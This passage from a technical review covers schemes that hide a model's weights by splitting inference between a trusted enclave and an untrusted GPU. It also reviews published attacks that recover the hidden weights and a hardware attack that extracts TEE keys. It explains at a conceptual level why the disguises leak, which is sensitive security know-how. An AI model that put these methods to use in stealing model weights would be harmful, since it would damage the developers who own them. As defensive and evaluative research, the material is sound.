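Li and colleagues also ran TEESlice with the backbone on the ordinary CPU instead of the GPU. Over the 20 models, it was 18 times as fast as the whole model in SGX, compared with 23 times with the GPU. Most of the gain therefore came from moving the backbone out of SGX. For ResNet18, the unprotected model on the CPU processed 80 images per second, more than TEESlice did with the GPU.

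### The supply of pads

None of these speeds includes preparing the pads. Several of the paper's reviewers worried that a device in heavy use would run out of them. Zhang and colleagues replied that the device could request a new batch from the developer when, for example, less than 5% remained. This would work, but the device would need a connection and have to download pads for every image it processes.

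The TEE could make its own pads instead, but it would then have to do most of the work that offloading was meant to avoid. In continuous use, such a device would probably be little faster than one that ran the whole model in the TEE.

Reusing pads saves time but is unsafe. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked a different scheme from TEESlice, one that mixes its pads from a small fixed set. They found that fresh pads made a protected language model 37 to 55 times slower than pads mixed this way, but the fixed set let them recover the model's secrets. TEESlice's design never reuses a pad, so it avoids this weakness but runs more slowly than it would with reused pads.

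### Where the evidence stops

TEESlice needs a public model that suits the private task. A company that trained its own model from scratch has no public backbone to offload, and publishing one would reveal part of what it wants to protect. Black-box stealing also remains possible, and Zhang and colleagues treat defences against it as a separate problem. Their tests used only label outputs, so they do not measure how much an attacker would gain from an app that also reported confidence scores.

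Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Zhang et al. attacked only one language model, BART, on three yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same and whether one sentence follows from another. The stolen copy's accuracy averaged 55.5% against TEESlice, 56.1% against the black-box baseline and 81.5% with no protection. On the first and third tasks, the copy was about as accurate as guessing under both TEESlice and the baseline.

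A limited search found no independent test of TEESlice and no published attack on it. The case for its secrecy depends less on testing than ShadowNet's did, because the GPU receives only public weights and padded values. But the same group designed the scheme, ran the attacks and wrote the extended study.

That study also adapts TEESlice to large language models, using small add-on layers called LoRA adapters as the private slices. Li and colleagues tested this version on vision transformers, image classifiers that share the basic architecture of language models. The slices accounted for about 0.09% of the computation, and accuracy changed little. The team did not report any attack tests on these models.

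## Whether splitting can protect large language models

TEESlice requires the developer to train a model's private part separately, whereas most later schemes for language models start from a finished model and disguise its weights, as ShadowNet does. One reason is that a language model has no obvious part to hide. *SecureInfer* (*SecureInfer*, 2025), which proposes another split, notes that sensitive information is spread across a language model's layers and attention heads, so rules based on a layer's depth or the size of its weights suit language models even less than they suit image classifiers.

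The TEE must be able to undo the disguise with little computation. In BERT, a small language model, a typical weight matrix has 768 columns of 768 numbers, and each column produces one output. Applying the matrix to one word takes about 590,000 multiplications, of which the TEE can practically do only a few thousand. The disguise can therefore do little more than multiply each column by a secret number and shuffle the columns. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared eight earlier schemes in *Game of Arrows* and found that all but GroupCover relied mainly on these two operations.

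### Why scaling and reordering leak

Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction. Moving the column to another place in the matrix does not change its direction either. If the public base model contains the column (3.1, 3.9), an attacker can see that (6, 8) points in almost the same direction and that a column such as (4, −3) does not.

The comparison works because fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the columns. Wang and colleagues measured the change on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its public counterpart and 0.80 from the next closest public column.

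The ArrowMatch attack uses these directions to put the columns back in order. It then estimates the columns' lengths from the public model and corrects the estimates by training on a few of the protected model's outputs. The team tested it on SOTER, ShadowNet and three newer schemes, using language and image models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made under the black-box baseline. With no protection, they were 1.70 times as accurate.

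An attacker who used the disguised weights unchanged did much worse, at about 0.64 times the baseline. Several designers had tested their schemes only against this naive attack, which helps explain why the schemes had looked secure.

### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

Wang and colleagues proposed a fix called ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of the columns as well as scaling and shuffling them. It adds a different multiple of one secret mask to each column in a matrix. Suppose the mask is (5, −2), and the TEE doubles the column (3, 4) and adds three times the mask. The GPU receives (6, 8) + (15, −6) = (21, 2), which no longer resembles the public column. The computation for the input (1, 1) runs as follows.

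1. The GPU returns 21 + 2 = 23.
2. The TEE applies the mask to the input and gets 5 − 2 = 3. It subtracts three times this from 23, which leaves 14.
3. The TEE halves 14 and gets 7, the correct output for (3, 4).

Because all the columns share one mask, the TEE performs the multiplication in step 2 only once per input. On a PC with SGX, ArrowCloak ran on average 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. ArrowMatch's accuracy against ArrowCloak fell to 1.10 times the baseline. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would amount to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a mathematical problem that underlies several encryption schemes.

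A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) rejected that argument and broke the scheme in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. A proof of security would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak in a form that resembles LWE, which doesn't show that it is hard to break. The rounding in their version also changes the equation, and trained weights lack the randomness that LWE requires.

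The practical weakness is that all columns share the same mask. It moves every column along the same line, so the part of each column at right angles to that line changes only in scale. In the example, the direction (2, 5) is at right angles to the mask. Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives 26 for the original column (3, 4) and double that, 52, for the disguised column (21, 2). With two dimensions, the mask leaves only this one direction to compare with the public model, but in BERT it affects one dimension out of 768 and leaves 767.

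The mask's direction is secret, but it recurs in so many columns that an attacker can estimate it statistically. Liu and colleagues' estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees in the layers they measured. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, matched 99.92 to 100% of the hidden columns in six models without querying the protected models. The three recovered classifiers scored within 1.59 percentage points of the originals. On BERT, the attack took less than 12 seconds.

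Using more masks can make the attack fail, but offloading would then save the TEE no work. With 512 mask directions, the recovered BERT agreed with the original on only 48% of film reviews, about as often as guessing would on this two-way task. However, removing that many masks would take the TEE about as much arithmetic as running the protected layers itself.

### One form for seven schemes

Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight changes in seven schemes all fit one formula,

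(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π,

where *W* is the original matrix, *S* changes a few individual weights, *L* adds masks that share a few directions, *D* rescales the columns and Π reorders them. ArrowCloak uses the last three operations, and the other six schemes use one each. Even combined, these operations never mix the columns, so each column's direction remains largely recoverable.

Zhou and colleagues tested their attack, Collapse, on five of the schemes and on a combination of all four operations. They attacked only the weight changes, not the complete systems. The table shows their results beside ArrowMatch's. Each figure is the stolen copy's accuracy divided by the black-box baseline, and a dash means the study did not report a test. The two studies used different sets of models and tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

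| Protection | ArrowMatch | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| SOTER | 1.68 | – |
| ShadowNet | 1.67 | – |
| TransLinkGuard | 1.68 | 1.45 |
| TSQP | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| NNSplitter | – | 1.45 |
| LoRO | – | 1.45 |
| ArrowCloak | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| All four operations combined | – | 1.44 |
| Zhou and colleagues' repair | – | 1.00 |

LoRO's results suggest that a scheme's protection depends heavily on the attack. Xiong et al. (2025) reported a relative stealing accuracy of 0.94 for their scheme, *LoRO*, and at least 3.37 for earlier ones. Under the Collapse attack, however, LoRO did no better than the earlier schemes.

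Several schemes change their secrets regularly as a precaution, but this can help the attacker. Collapse compares at least four differently masked versions of the same weights to find and remove the masks, and every change of secrets gives the attacker another version.

The repair mixes both the rows and the columns of the matrix, with about the same runtime overhead as ArrowCloak. Its results averaged 1.00, equal to the baseline, but ranged from 0.78 to 1.31, and Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise. ArrowCloak had also come close to the baseline when its designers tested it against the attack it was built to stop.

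Wang, Guan and colleagues say existing designs sacrifice either speed or security. They offer *SLIM*, a scheme presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, as a way to avoid that trade-off.

### Reused noise

The scheme that Saini and colleagues broke by exploiting reused pads was modelled on TransLinkGuard. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights and adds noise to some of the data that the TEE sends to the GPU. The TEE makes this noise by combining a small fixed set of patterns in new random proportions each time.

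Every mixture of ten noise patterns stays within the same ten dimensions, while the relevant layer input in LLaMA-3 8B, an open language model, has 14,336 dimensions. After about a dozen samples, an attacker can identify the dimensions that contain noise and filter them out, which exposes the secret order of the weights. The attack takes only proportionally longer with more patterns, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory could hold at most about 56 patterns per layer.

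Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The reconstructed 8B model solved 82.34% of the problems in a school mathematics test, the same share as the original. These attacks ran on simulations of the protocol in which the attacker could choose the TEE's inputs. A TEE that first verified the GPU's results, as TEESlice can, might be harder to attack this way.

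The same shortcut defeats the integrity checks in SOTER and TSQP. To catch tampering, their TEEs add test inputs whose correct outputs are already known to the GPU's work. But these inputs also come from a small fixed set, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

Fresh noise would fix this weakness, but it increased the time the protected 8B model took to begin answering a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds.

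### Models without a public base

A frontier laboratory usually trains its main models from scratch and keeps the base model secret. ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all compare the disguised weights with a public base model, so they do not directly apply to these models. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, by replacing the correct base model with an independently trained one of the same architecture. Correct matches fell from 100% to 0.09%, and the recovered model did little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the disguises that need less computation may be viable for models trained from scratch.

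That suggestion rests on the failure of known attacks, which were designed for fine-tuned models. Collapse can remove ArrowCloak's type of mask before it uses the public model, leaving the original columns with unknown lengths and in an unknown order. None of these studies tests whether an attacker could work out the lengths and order from regularities within the network. Saini and colleagues' attack needs no public model. A laboratory could also lose its advantage later if the base of a protected model leaked or the laboratory released it.

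TEESlice also cannot protect a language model whose base weights are secret, because it needs a public backbone. Li and colleagues propose a version for language models that uses LoRA adapters. It suits a company that adapts an open-weight model to its own data, since only the adapters are secret. Developers often merge the adapters into the base weights for speed, but doing so here would put private information back on the GPU.

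Even where the method fits, the many small exchanges between the GPU and the TEE are slow. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore shields only the adapters judged most useful to a thief and offloads the others to the GPU. This saves time but again exposes some privately trained weights, so its security depends on how well the developer can measure which weights would help a thief. In the 2024 tests on image classifiers, it was hard to predict which weights needed shielding.

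### Protecting the GPU instead

With a GPU TEE, the weights don't need to be disguised. They travel to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts and computes with them where the host's operating system cannot read them. Remote attestation then covers the GPU as well as the CPU.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the H100 data-centre GPU. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) benchmarked it on that generation of GPUs and found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Most of the slowdown came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the GPU. The largest models need several GPUs, and NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the direct links between GPUs.

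Splitting remains relevant mainly where such hardware is missing. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that mature support was mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server GPUs. In June 2024, Li and colleagues priced one of these, the H100, at about $30,000, and the RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card without the feature, at less than $2,000. The difference matters much more to someone running a model at home than to a laboratory that already buys server GPUs.

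Phones and small computers may have another option. ASGARD (2025) extends a device's TEE to the AI accelerator built into the same chip, so the whole model can run under protection. It uses virtualisation, in which a small layer of trusted software controls access to memory and devices. The system was built on an existing Arm chip without changing the manufacturer's closed software, and the paper reports almost no slowdown. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses TrustZone to protect language models on phones, where memory is again a main obstacle.

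All these designs depend on the TEE, which an owner with physical access can also attack. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that an attacker could place a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, observe the encrypted traffic, and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD TEEs. These included the keys that prove a TEE is genuine. With them, the attacker could also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPU TEEs and run a workload without the protection it was supposed to have.

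Splitting does not prevent such attacks. The risk is greatest on a customer's premises, where the owner can open the machine undisturbed. In a laboratory's own data centre, an attacker would first have to get past the guards or work there.

### What the guidance asks for

The best-known guidance on protecting the weights of frontier models is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Its priorities include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting who can access the weights, and hardening the software through which people use the model.

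To protect weights in use, the RAND study recommends confidential computing, or running the model inside a TEE. It also calls for developing specialised hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, much as banks keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant modules. Neither recommendation relies on splitting a model between a TEE and an untrusted GPU.

*Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a similar approach, in which services decrypt users' data and model weights only inside environments whose hardware and software they have verified by attestation.
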